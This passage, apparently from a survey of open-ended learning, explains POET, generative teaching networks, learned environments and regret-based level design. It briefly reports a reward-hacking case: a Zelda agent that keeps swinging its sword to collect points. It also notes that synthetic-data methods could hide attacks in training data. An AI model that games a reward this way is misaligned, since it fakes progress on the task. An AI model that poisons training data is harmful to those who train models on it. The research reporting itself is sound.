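In the new version, a small neural network generates the terrain. It takes a horizontal position as input and returns the height of the ground there, so running it on every position produces a landscape. The networks start without hidden units, which gives flat or sloping ground. Mutations then change their weights and add units and connections, and the landscapes gradually become more intricate. In principle, such a network can describe any landscape at any resolution. The runs produced jagged, uneven ground, unlike the regular stumps and gaps of the 2019 version. The walker's network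 and reward stayed the same.

This encoding makes it hard to tell how different two courses are. Two terrain networks with very different weights can draw nearly the same ground, and there is no obvious way to subtract one network from another that has a different number of units. Wang and colleagues instead compared courses by their effect on the walkers. They reasoned that a course poses a new kind of challenge if the walkers rank in a new order on it. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course with high stumps.

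To compute the measure, POET first scores all current and retired walkers on the course. It then clips the scores between a lower and an upper bound, because differences among walkers that fail completely, or among walkers that have mastered the course, are little evidence of what a walker can learn there. Finally, it replaces the scores with ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is again its average distance to the five nearest others.

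Suppose there are three walkers, A, B and C:

| Course | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranks of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle hills | 250 | 180 | 90 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 120 | 170 | 210 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Jagged rock | 290 | 200 | 60 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The distance between the hills and the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, the largest possible with three walkers. The distance between the hills and the jagged rock is 0, however different they look, because both put the walkers in the same order. Adding a new kind of walker can change that distance. If a fourth walker, D, scores 100 on the hills and 295 on the rock, the ranks of A, B, C and D become 0.5, 0.17, −0.5 and −0.17 on the hills, and 0.17, −0.17, −0.5 and 0.5 on the rock, and the distance rises to about 0.82.

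The measure needs no knowledge of the domain, and POET already has many of the scores from its transfer contests. But because it depends on the current walkers, it can't detect a new challenge that they all find equally difficult. It also uses ranks, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of fifty. Wang and colleagues tested it with the 2019 encoding, for which the old hand-made measure was about as good as could be expected. With the new measure, POET reached the same variety and difficulty but needed 82.4% more computation.

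A stricter rule for transfers saved some of this computation. An outside walker must first beat the best of the current walker's last five scores without a training step on the new course. If it does, it gets one training step there and must beat the same score again. This prevents a walker from taking over a course through one lucky attempt. The share of contests that outside walkers won fell from about 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same results as before with 79.7% of the computation. When Wang and colleagues removed the training step, the results were poor.

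### Counting new challenges

An open-ended algorithm has no final task, so it has no final score. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring progress by the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. A course counts if, when POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard as judged against all the walkers the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker solves it later in the run. If the count keeps rising, POET is still creating new courses that walkers learn to cross.

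On this measure, the original POET kept up with Enhanced POET at first but levelled off after around 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, although somewhat more slowly after about 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, on which walkers need more training before they score well enough for the courses to reproduce. They ran each version five times. A run of Enhanced POET had 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours.

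The two versions differ in encoding, novelty measure and transfer rule, so the comparison shows that the changes work together but not how much each one contributes. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old encoding. They expect the new version to level off eventually too, because this walker can physically cross only so much. They think the obstacle courses impose this limit and the algorithm itself has none, but that is a conjecture, since they tested the algorithm only on obstacle courses.

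ANNECS also counts every qualifying course equally. A run that kept generating slightly different rough ground, just hard enough to need more practice, would score as well as one that generated entirely new kinds of terrain. ANNECS measures whether a run is still producing learnable tasks but doesn't measure whether they are useful.

### Were the tests fair?

The 2020 experiments repeated the earlier comparison with new courses. From each of five POET runs, Wang and colleagues took one course from the first tenth, one from the middle and one from the last tenth, choosing the course with the lowest initial score each time. They tried to solve these 15 courses with evolution strategies and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each method trained either directly on the course or on a series of versions that started flat and grew to full height in steps of 2%. Five attempts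 at every combination made 300 runs. These controls solved courses from early in the POET runs but failed on those from the end.

All of these comparisons are weakened by using courses POET had already solved as targets, so only the other methods could fail. In a large space of possible courses, a run will solve some that suit its particular walkers, but nobody knows how it would do on a hard course chosen beforehand. In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a given target, and argue that the results of an algorithm without a target can only be analysed afterwards. That is a fair reply, but the experiments show only that an optimiser can learn things inside POET that it can't learn alone, not that POET is a good way to solve a particular problem. The evidence for transfers is stronger on this point because it includes a comparison on 3,000 randomly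 drawn courses, although that comparison measured distances between courses and didn't test walkers on them.

The computing budgets were also less equal than they look. The 2019 curriculum got as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, but a POET run also trains many other walkers, and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter. Someone who wanted to solve one particular course would need the whole run, though that run solves many courses at once.

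*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out another limit. Because POET stores the random seed, a walker only has to cross one fixed arrangement of obstacles to solve a course, not new arrangements of the same difficulty. The paper's method, covered in a later section, trains a single walker on constantly changing courses and succeeds on some extremely challenging ones with far less computation.

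In the 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues also respond to the objection that POET is close to a random walk through possible problems. They argue that the walkers learned meaningful skills, such as crossing ground like dried lava, walking efficiently on the flat and bracing for a landing after a long fall, and that no other method seemed able to teach these from scratch. These skills do count against the objection, but the researchers picked the examples. A run that admitted courses at random would be a more direct test, and neither paper reports one.

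### What happened when others tried it

Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, pointed out that researchers still knew little about how POET behaves, since the original results came from only three runs. They applied the algorithm to two simple video games. In their version of *Zelda*, the player has to pick up a key and carry it to a door while monsters give chase. In *Solarfox*, the player collects coins while enemies shoot from the edges. Mutations add, remove or move objects on the map. These games reward the player only occasionally, unlike walking, so a range of scores no longer works as a test of difficulty. Dharna and colleagues instead rejected a level as too easy if an agent that moved at random could win it, and as too hard if a program that plans ahead by simulating moves could not win it.

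The agents solved 85% of the playable *Solarfox* levels. In *Zelda* they solved 64% of the levels with one door, but only 13% when a level could have several. Part of the problem was the reward, which gave points for killing monsters as well as for winning. One agent took the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever. With a reward for reaching the door quickly and staying alive, the agents solved 90% and 83% of the one-door levels in two runs, and 29% of the levels with several doors.

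Dharna and colleagues also repeated the comparison with direct training. Direct training failed on *Zelda* levels from late in a run, as it had with the walkers. But it solved the *Solarfox* levels they had labelled hard, so POET's indirect route wasn't necessary in that game. They found that the levels tended to become too difficult for the agents over time. Mutations add more to a level than they take away, and POET retires the oldest and simplest levels first.

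A follow-up, *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), traced where the successful agents came from in eight *Zelda* runs. The researchers grouped levels by features such as the number of monsters and the length of the shortest route. Most transfers took place between similar levels, but the researchers conclude that the rarer transfers between groups mattered for 39% to 75% of the solved levels in the runs with a difficulty test. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as the share of solved levels that had such a transfer, and in another as the chance that a level with such a transfer got solved. The researchers also didn't run a version that blocked only transfers between groups, so they showed that these transfers accompany success but not that they cause it.

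They switched off the difficulty test in two runs. Most levels then became alike, and the share of solved levels dropped from between 83% and 90% to 61% with one door, and from 29% to 10% with several. Some of the drop may come from unsolvable levels that the test would have excluded. The loss of variety is more informative, because it suggests that the test both saves time on hopeless levels and keeps the levels varied enough for transfers to be useful.

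*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to an independent replication of Enhanced POET. Nasir and colleagues reran Enhanced POET on the walking problem with 20 active courses instead of 40, and with two random seeds. The number of new courses created and solved began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, much earlier than in the original runs. A version with a smaller walker network did much worse. They conclude that a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. When they let the walkers' networks grow by adding units and connections, the best version kept creating and solving new courses at a steady pace.

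They also confirmed that transfers matter. Versions of their method with no transfers, or with random ones, did so poorly that they stopped those runs early. A full run of any version took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, which explains why they used only two seeds and probably why so few groups have repeated the experiments. With so little data, the difference between 13,000 and 30,000 iterations could come from the smaller population or from chance.

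Their result does suggest that the agent can limit POET too, contrary to the claim that only the domain does. Wang and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that the walker's fixed body restricts which gaps it can cross. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette's *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) extends POET so that the walker's body evolves along with its controller. Other successors change how the environments are generated. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several that use a language model to produce them, in some cases as program code.

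### Specialists

POET ends with a collection of walkers, each suited to its own course. In 2020, Wang and colleagues took the walkers from the first 80 courses solved in one run and tried each walker on all 80. Most walkers failed on courses that POET created much later than their own, and they had limited success on earlier, usually easier ones. No walker could solve most of the courses.

Dharna and colleagues found the same in *Zelda*, including in the pattern of transfers. If one agent had learned to play every level well, its copies would have taken over all the levels and transfers would have stopped, but this never happened. They suspect that their type of network, which sees the whole map at once, makes it harder to learn general rules.

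The walkers with growing networks may have been less specialised. Nasir and colleagues tested agents from each version on 60 courses that the other versions had made, and the best version's agents solved 90% of them. Within a run, later agents also did better than earlier ones across the run's courses. But the 60-course test used a group of agents, so it doesn't show that any single agent could cross nearly all the courses.

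POET's walkers specialise because of how they are trained. Between transfers, a walker practises on only one course, and to win a contest for a course it needs to do well only on that course. Unlike PowerPlay, POET doesn't have to protect old skills, but it also doesn't reward a walker for having several. Wang and colleagues suggested scoring walkers on combinations of courses to encourage general skills, and left this to future work.

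They also proposed using POET to generate tasks for meta-learning. It would create whole new environments, whereas Gupta and colleagues had generated only new rewards. Neither POET paper tested this. The walkers have no memory, so they can't learn during an attempt, and POET selects them for their scores, not for how fast they improve. A walker that beats the local one after a single training step is a good starting point for that course, which is a little like what MAML optimizes for. But MAML adjusts its starting weights to suit a whole distribution of tasks, while POET only picks the best of its existing walkers.

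## How do generative teaching networks learn to produce training data?

POET mutates its obstacle courses at random and keeps those on which a walker scores in the right range. In *Generative Teaching Networks*, Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019) instead used gradients to train one neural network, the generator, to produce data from which another, the learner, quickly learns a chosen task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The task stays fixed and only the training data changes, so this is a target-task approach in Clune's sense, although Clune and two of his POET co-authors, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on it.

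### The two loops

The generator G takes a vector of random noise *z* and a label *y*, such as "7", and returns an image. Nothing rewards it for realistic images. One round of training works like this:

1. Create a new learner with a randomly drawn architecture and random starting weights.
2. Have the generator produce a batch of labelled images, and train the learner on it for one step. Repeat this for *T* steps.
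3. Test the learner on real images and measure its error.
4. Calculate how the error would change with each of the generator's weights, and adjust those weights to reduce it.
5. Discard the learner.

The inner loop (step 2) is gradient descent with momentum, which also carries forward part of the earlier gradients:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · Σₛ βᵗ⁻ˢ ∇ℓ(G(zₛ, yₛ), yₛ, θₛ)

Here θ stands for the learner's weights, ℓ for its loss on the generated images, α for the step size and β for the momentum, and *s* runs from 0 to *t*. The outer loop looks for the generator weights ω that minimise the average loss on real images after the last step:

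min_ω 𝔼[L_real(θ_T(ω))]

The average is over the randomly drawn learners. The same calculation also adjusts α and β. MAML also differentiates through the learner's training, but it changes the learner's starting weights. Here the starting weights stay random and the data change.

Suppose the learner has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and the real task is to predict y = 2x, so the correct weight is 2. The generator supplies one example, with a fixed label of 1 and an adjustable input x. With the loss ½(θx − 1)² and a step size of 0.5, one training step changes the weight to 0.5x. An input of 1 gives a weight of 0.5, which is too low, so the outer loop raises the input until it reaches 4, which gives the correct weight of 2.

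The resulting example has the wrong label, since an input of 4 should have the label 8. It works only because it moves this learner's weight the right distance in one step. A second step on the same example would take the weight to −12, and one step would take a learner that started at 1 to −5. Such and colleagues draw a new learner in every round so that the data work for many starting points and architectures.

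### Why the gradients are unstable

A change in an early batch alters the learner's weights, which alters the next gradient, and so on to the end of training. For gradient descent without momentum, the effect of the weights at step *t* on the final weights is a product with one factor per step:

∂θ_T/∂θₜ = (I − αH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − αHₜ)

Hₛ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step *s*. If every factor multiplies a change by 1.2, the change grows about 340-fold over 32 steps and more than ten-billion-fold over 128. If every factor multiplies it by 0.8, less than a thousandth of it remains after 32 steps. The generator's gradients are then either enormous or close to zero.

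Such and colleagues first tried to stabilise training by combining these gradients with estimates from evolution strategies. This helped, but training still diverged whenever they increased the number of inner steps. They then used *weight normalisation*, which writes each weight vector as W = g · V/‖V‖ and trains the number g and the vector V separately, so g alone sets the length of W. With V = (3, 4) and g = 2, for example, W is (1.2, 1.6), and making V ten times longer would leave W unchanged.

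Such et al. applied weight normalization to both the generator and the learner. Across 20 runs with different settings, training became much less sensitive to the settings and the learners did better, so they dropped the evolution strategies. They suggest that weight normalization may also help MAML and other methods that differentiate through training, but they did not test this.

The other problem is memory, because the outer gradient needs the network's activations from every inner step, while ordinary training stores them for only one step at a time. Such and colleagues stored only the learner's weights after each step and recomputed the activations when needed. This let them handle networks with tens of millions of weights over hundreds of steps on a single GPU, with about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary gradients.

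### Learning to read digits in 32 steps

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each learner trained for 32 steps on batches of 128 generated images, or 4,096 in all. One control trained on random batches of real digits for the same number of steps. The other used dataset distillation, which optimises the pixels of the training images without a generator. All three methods tuned the learner's step size and momentum in the outer loop.

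*Dataset Distillation* (2018) had already shown that 10 synthetic images could train a network with fixed starting weights to 94% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99% after full training. Training is harder with random starting weights, for which Such and colleagues quote an accuracy of 79.5% with 100 synthetic images.

The generated data significantly outperformed both controls. In Uber's own summary of the work, Clune, Rawal and colleagues (2019) reported 98.9% accuracy after 32 steps, which took about half a second. Training the generator took about an hour on one GPU. But the advantage is limited to short training. In a separate experiment with a generator optimised for 16 steps, learners kept improving with longer training on new generated images, but real data eventually became more effective.

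Such and colleagues also tested how much control the generator should have over the order of the images. Instead of drawing the noise vectors at random, they could learn them along with the generator's weights, at almost no extra cost:

| Version | Inputs to the generator | Order of the images |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | Random noise | Random |
| All shuffled | 4,096 learned vectors | Random |
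| Shuffled batch | 32 learned batches of 128 vectors | Fixed within batches, random between them |
| Full curriculum | 32 learned batches of 128 vectors | Fixed |

The full curriculum, which fixes both the order of the batches and which images appear together, did best, and the version without a curriculum did worst. Because the full curriculum is the same for every learner, it can't respond to one that is learning poorly. Such and colleagues suggested a generator that receives the learner's outputs and adjusts the difficulty, but did not build one.

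### Images that people can't recognise

Many of the generated digits look nothing like digits, and people can't recognise the images generated for the second domain, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Learners can still learn from these images. In the MNIST curriculum, learners exceed 98% accuracy before they see any recognisable digits, which appear only in the last two batches.

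Such and colleagues consider three explanations for why the generated images look unrealistic. Realistic images might work better but be too hard to find because the gradients are unstable. Unrealistic images might be better training data, for example because one image can combine several styles of 7. Or realism might make no difference, in which case unrealistic images would turn up more often because there are more of them. The average of all the generated images for a digit is recognisable, but this fits all three explanations. Adding a penalty for unrealistic images, as in a generative adversarial network, made the digits look much more realistic.

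The outer loop optimizes only the learner's final score, so the generated images need not resemble real ones. This is harmless when real images are available to test the learner on. Without that test, nobody could tell by looking at the generated images whether they teach anything useful.

### Cheaper searches for network architectures

Such and colleagues used the method mainly to speed up neural architecture search, in which an algorithm tries many network designs to find the best. Training every candidate fully takes a lot of computation, so they trained each one for 128 steps on generated images and ranked the candidates by accuracy.

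They compared this ranking with one based on 100 epochs (passes through the training set) of real data. Across all designs, the rank correlation was only 0.3606, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the half ranked highest using the generated data, it rose to 0.5582, slightly above the 0.5235 they report for three epochs of real data, with about a ninth of the computation per design. The generator had trained only with small, simple networks, so its data also worked for architectures not used in its training.

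They then tried 800 randomly drawn designs and trained the best one at length on real data. The table compares the result with those from other ways of evaluating random designs. Weight sharing reuses trained weights across designs, and a hypernetwork predicts the weights of a new design.

| Evaluation method | Final error on CIFAR-10 | Weights | GPU-days for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 3.88 ± 0.08% | 12.4 million | 10 |
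| Generated data | 3.84 ± 0.06% | 8.2 million | 0.67 |
| Weight sharing | 3.92% | 3.9 million | 0.25 |
| Hypernetwork | 4.3 ± 0.1% | 5.1 million | 0.42 |

The final errors with generated and real data barely differ, so the gain is in using less compute. The 0.67 GPU-days are 16 hours, half for training the generator and half for evaluating the designs. Weight sharing used even less compute, and its error was only 0.08 percentage points higher, or 8 of the 10,000 test images. Each search ran only once, and the ± figures come from retraining the same design five times, so they don't show how much the result would vary between searches.

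### From datasets to environments

In a small experiment, Such and colleagues applied the method to CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The generator produced pairs of states and actions, and a new agent learned to imitate them in a single training step on a batch of 512. By the end of the generator's training, these agents kept the pole up for about 190 of the 200 frames. Training the generator took about as many simulator steps as training one agent directly, and the generator could then train any number of agents with very little extra computation. Such and colleagues tried only one agent architecture. They suggested that a generator could also produce a whole environment for an agent to explore.

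Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, did this. Their network takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reward, so an agent can use it as if it were a simulator. The inner loop trains an agent in this synthetic environment, and the outer loop tests it in the real one:

ψ* = argmax_ψ F(θ*(ψ); E_real), where θ*(ψ) = argmax_θ F(θ; E_syn,ψ)

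F is the agent's total reward, θ are the agent's weights, and ψ are the weights of the synthetic environment E_syn. The outer loop used evolution strategies, which also train POET's walkers, to avoid unstable gradients.

On CartPole, agents needed an average of 6,818 training steps in the synthetic environment, compared with 16,887 in the real one. Learning the environment took more real interactions than training one agent directly, so it saves interactions only when training many agents. The learned environments also worked with a closely related learning algorithm, but less reliably with a less similar one. The method failed on harder problems such as making a robot run, which Ferreira and colleagues attribute to their population of only 16. Learning only the reward and keeping the real physics was easier to scale.

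In *Discovering Minimal Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liesen, Lu and colleagues (2024) also used the network to generate the starting states, and most of the environments then ended over 80% of episodes after one step. An environment with one-step episodes is called a *contextual bandit*. They prove that for every Markov decision process there is a contextual bandit whose optimal policies are all optimal in the original. For example, a maze normally rewards an agent only at the exit, which may be thirty moves away. A one-step version could put the agent in some cell, let it choose a direction, give it the total reward it could expect after that move, and end the episode. An agent that always chooses the direction with the highest reward in this version will also find the shortest route through the real maze.

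Restricting the environments to one step barely reduced performance. With a population of 256 and 2,000 generations, compared with 16 and 200 in the earlier work, the method also produced training environments for simulated walking robots. It had to test the agents on short episodes first and then on gradually longer ones, because otherwise they learned only to balance. Agents needed 10,000 steps in these environments, compared with millions in the originals. Liesen and colleagues acknowledge that building such an environment takes far more computation than training an agent directly.

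They made up for some of this in a meta-learning experiment, which trained a neural network to replace part of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training it on the one-step version of a pendulum problem took about a hundredth of the environment steps needed with the original problem and worked about as well. The learned algorithm also matched the standard one on a hopping robot it had not trained on. These results are evidence that generated data can reduce the number of environment steps meta-learning needs. But a one-step environment's rewards already include the results of exploration, so agents can't practise exploring in one episode and using what they found in the next, as Duan and colleagues' agents did in mazes.

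Other researchers have compressed environments into even less data. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) used evolution strategies to find sets of just four state-action pairs that trained competitive agents for continuous control problems. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (Wilhelm and Ventura, 2025) returned to differentiating through training. On the Atari game *Centipede*, ten synthetic examples and one training step produced agents that averaged 8,042 points, compared with 8,011 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Creating the examples took 8 hours and 17 minutes, about nine times as long as training one agent the ordinary way, but each new agent then trained in 0.18 seconds. *Space Invaders*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong* required too much computation to compress fully.

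Wilhelm and Ventura optimised the examples directly because a generator did worse in their preliminary tests, the opposite of what Such and colleagues found on MNIST. The difference may come from scale, since a generator can reuse what it learns across 4,096 images but gains little from reuse with only ten examples. The success of Wilhelm and Ventura's CartPole examples also depended on the agents' starting weights. On the standard problem, agents averaged 500 points even with layers of other sizes, but only 238 when their starting weights came from a different random distribution.

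### Training runs that are too long to differentiate

Such and colleagues trained their learners for 32 or 128 steps, whereas a full training run can take tens of thousands. *Learning to Generate Synthetic Training Data using Gradient Matching and Implicit Differentiation* (2022) describes differentiating through the whole run as inconvenient in practice because of its memory use, and reports equal or better results with methods that avoid it. Gradient matching, for example, adjusts the synthetic data so that each training step on them resembles a step on real data.

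Much of dataset distillation has since moved in this direction. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) notes that matching single steps can miss long-term effects, which led researchers to match whole training trajectories. According to *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss* (2026), matching methods still need a lot of computation and often tie the data to a particular architecture. It says SRe²L, which separates the two loops, was the first method to scale efficiently to ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs.

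*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made the original approach more practical. Its algorithm saves only a few training states and reruns training from them to recover the rest. For 1,000 training steps, it can store about 30 states instead of 1,000 by running the training four times. It computes exact gradients over thousands of steps for models with billions of weights.

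The gradients of standard training were still often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues also changed the training, for example by scaling down the network's final output. These changes slightly reduced accuracy. They used the method to select training data, find a schedule of step sizes, and alter a small share of a training set so that the resulting model did worse, but they did not use it to train a generator.

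Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* by training a language model as the generator. It paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model trains on the paraphrases. Because text consists of separate words, a gradient can't pass directly into it. Thrush and colleagues instead reward each paraphrase by how much the second model's final score would change if that paraphrase counted slightly more in training.

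This gives remarkably fine control. Training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paraphrases made part of its weights form a scannable QR code. When the score measured how well the second model predicted Italian text, the generator began to paraphrase in Italian, although its instructions never mentioned translation. The QR code took 96 training steps and 98,304 paraphrases for each of the generator's 200 updates. In experiments with a larger second model, Thrush and colleagues could run only one training step per update. They warn that the technique could be used to hide attacks in ordinary-looking training data.

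### One known target

In all of this work, the researchers chose the target before training began, and the outer loop needed a score on it. The generated images and environments are formally tasks, since a learner trains on them against a loss or reward, but they all prepare it for the same target. A learner that finishes the MNIST curriculum can read digits but is no better prepared for the next problem. The method therefore doesn't produce the variety of tasks that meta-learning needs. At most, it has replaced a single real environment with one that takes less compute.

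Such and colleagues proposed combining their method with an open-ended algorithm such as POET because a neural network can in principle encode any environment, while POET's courses came from a narrow, hand-designed space. However, the generator improves by reducing the error on a target, and POET has no target. A combined method would need another signal, such as POET's range of acceptable scores or the learner's rate of progress. Clune and colleagues also wrote that much research remained before anyone could use the freedom to encode any environment "without getting lost in the sea of possibilities".

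Ferreira et al., Liesen et al., Wilhelm and Ventura, and Thrush et al. all kept a fixed target, and in 2024 Liesen et al. still listed synthetic simulators for open-ended learning as future work. *Generative playing networks*, proposed by Bontrager and Togelius in 2020, come closer to open-ended learning. According to Ferreira et al., this method trains a generator to make increasingly difficult environments, using a second network's estimate of what the agent will find challenging.

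## How can a generator keep tasks hard but solvable?

POET's range of acceptable scores removes the need for a target, but its designers chose that range for one walking problem. Other domains need a signal that works without a target or hand-set limits. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the blocks in a maze, and an algorithm decides which settings the learner should train on next. One complete choice of settings is called a *level*.

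### What to reward the generator for

The easiest option is to give the generator no goal. *Domain randomisation* draws the settings at random, ignoring the learner. It works well when random levels contain the challenges that matter. But blocks placed at random in a room rarely form walls, so the learner seldom meets anything like a maze.

Another option is to reward the generator when the learner does badly. This generator, called a *minimax adversary*, makes hard levels. But the surest way to keep the learner's score low is to wall off the goal, and then the learner gets no reward to learn from.

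Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, rewards the generator for *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score:

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ is the level, π is the learner's policy, U is the expected return, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. Since nobody knows the best policy, PAIRED trains a second agent alongside the learner and uses its score instead. Suppose the generator can choose between three mazes:

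| Maze | Second agent's score | Learner's score | Adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

A random generator chooses mazes without regard to difficulty, while an adversary that tries to make the learner fail chooses a sealed maze, which no agent can solve. A generator that maximises regret chooses a winding maze that another agent can solve but the learner can't yet solve reliably.

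Regret also favours the easiest of the levels that the learner fails. In these mazes, an agent scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the second agent solves one in a tenth of the allowed time and the other in half. The regret is 0.91 in the short maze and 0.55 in the long one, so the generator starts with the short one. Once the learner masters short mazes, their regret falls and the generator has to move on to longer ones, so the curriculum gets harder without anyone setting a difficulty schedule.

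### How PAIRED trains the generator

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator places the learner, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles, one object at a time.
2. The learner and the second agent each make several attempts at the maze.
3. PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best score minus the learner's average score. Taking the best score reduces noise.
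4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the second agent to raise the estimate, and the learner to lower it.

Dennis and colleagues also trained both agents on the maze's ordinary reward, using regret only to train the generator. These agents learned to solve more complex mazes, but the transfer results below come from agents trained on regret.

The regret estimate depends on the second agent. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimate is 0, and the generator gets no reward for proposing that maze.

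### The guarantee and its conditions

Dennis and colleagues prove what the learner ends up with if training settles down. Suppose the three networks reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which none of them can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose also that the generator and the second agent couldn't do better by changing theirs together. Then the learner follows a *minimax regret* policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

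π ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret_θ(π)

The proof treats the generator and the second agent as one player. This player tries to raise the same number that the learner tries to lower. This makes the game between them zero-sum, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

Two examples from the paper show why this policy might be desirable. In one, the first policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and the second scores 100 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Training on random levels favours the second policy, which averages 80 but fails a solvable level. Minimax regret favours the first, whose largest regret is 25 rather than 100. In the other example, the first policy scores 0 on both of two levels, and the second scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Training with an adversary based only on the worst score favours the first policy, which never achieves anything. Minimax regret favours the second,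 whose largest regret is only 1.

Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy can do so and if the gap between the worst successful score and the best failing score is larger than the spread of scores within either group. Their own maze reward doesn't meet the second condition, because failures score 0 and successes range from 0.1 to almost 1. In a maze so long that even the best policy scores 0.2, giving up has a regret of only 0.2, so a minimax regret policy might not solve it.

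The equilibrium is also an assumption, because networks that learn against one another by gradient steps may never reach one. If they do, but the generator and the second agent don't coordinate, the learner is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the second agent on every level, since it could always copy that agent. This guarantee is weak if the second agent performs poorly.

### Tests in unfamiliar mazes

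To test zero-shot generalisation, Dennis and colleagues put the trained learners into mazes that people had designed. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds, and each learner made ten attempts per maze:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The methods differed much less on simple layouts, such as four connected rooms. PAIRED clearly did better on the hard mazes, but it still failed most of the time, with nine successes in fifty attempts (18%). The researchers also tested populations of adversaries and learners as their closest approximation of POET. These learners solved mazes about as complex as those solved with random settings. The comparison is unfair to POET because it left out the score range that excludes impossible courses.

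The weakness was clearer in an experiment with a hopping robot, where the adversary could push on the robot's joints with a strength limit that rose over the first 300 training iterations. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward dropped to zero and stayed there. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and robots trained with it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

### Replaying levels instead of designing them

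*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generates levels at random and chooses which ones the learner should replay. It scores each level by the average size of the errors in the learner's predictions of its future reward. These errors are small in mazes that the learner always or never solves, because it soon learns to predict the outcome. They are large in mazes that it solves only occasionally, which are also the ones where it has something to learn.

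The scores go out of date as the learner changes, so the method mixes two probabilities:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1, and P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the learner last played the level. Suppose there are three levels, and the learner last played them, in rank order, 1, 2 and 7 episodes ago. With β = 1, P_score is 55%, 27% and 18%, and P_stale is 10%, 20% and 70%. With ρ = 0.1, the learner replays the levels with probabilities of 50%, 27% and 23%.

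This significantly improved scores on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection of generated games that Kirk and colleagues describe. Combined with the previous leading method, it raised test scores by 76% over a standard baseline.

The original method had no theory behind it. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) supplied one by treating the replay rule as a second teacher, which selects from levels a generator has made. If the replay rule maximises regret, the learner's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the best possible value by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻) times the share of training on random levels, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and half of the training on random levels, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

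Their remedy was to train on less data. In *Robust Prioritized Level Replay*, the learner plays new random levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and its weights change only during replays. They also replaced the score with two estimates of regret that need no second agent:

- *Positive value loss* averages the learner's prediction errors but counts only the moments when things went better than it had predicted.
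- *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the best score the learner has ever achieved on the level minus the score it now predicts.

In the winding maze, a learner that once scored 0.8 and now predicts a score of 0.1 would have a Maximum Monte Carlo regret estimate of 0.7. If it had never reached the goal, its best score would be 0 and the estimate would be no higher than 0, although the true regret would be 0.8.

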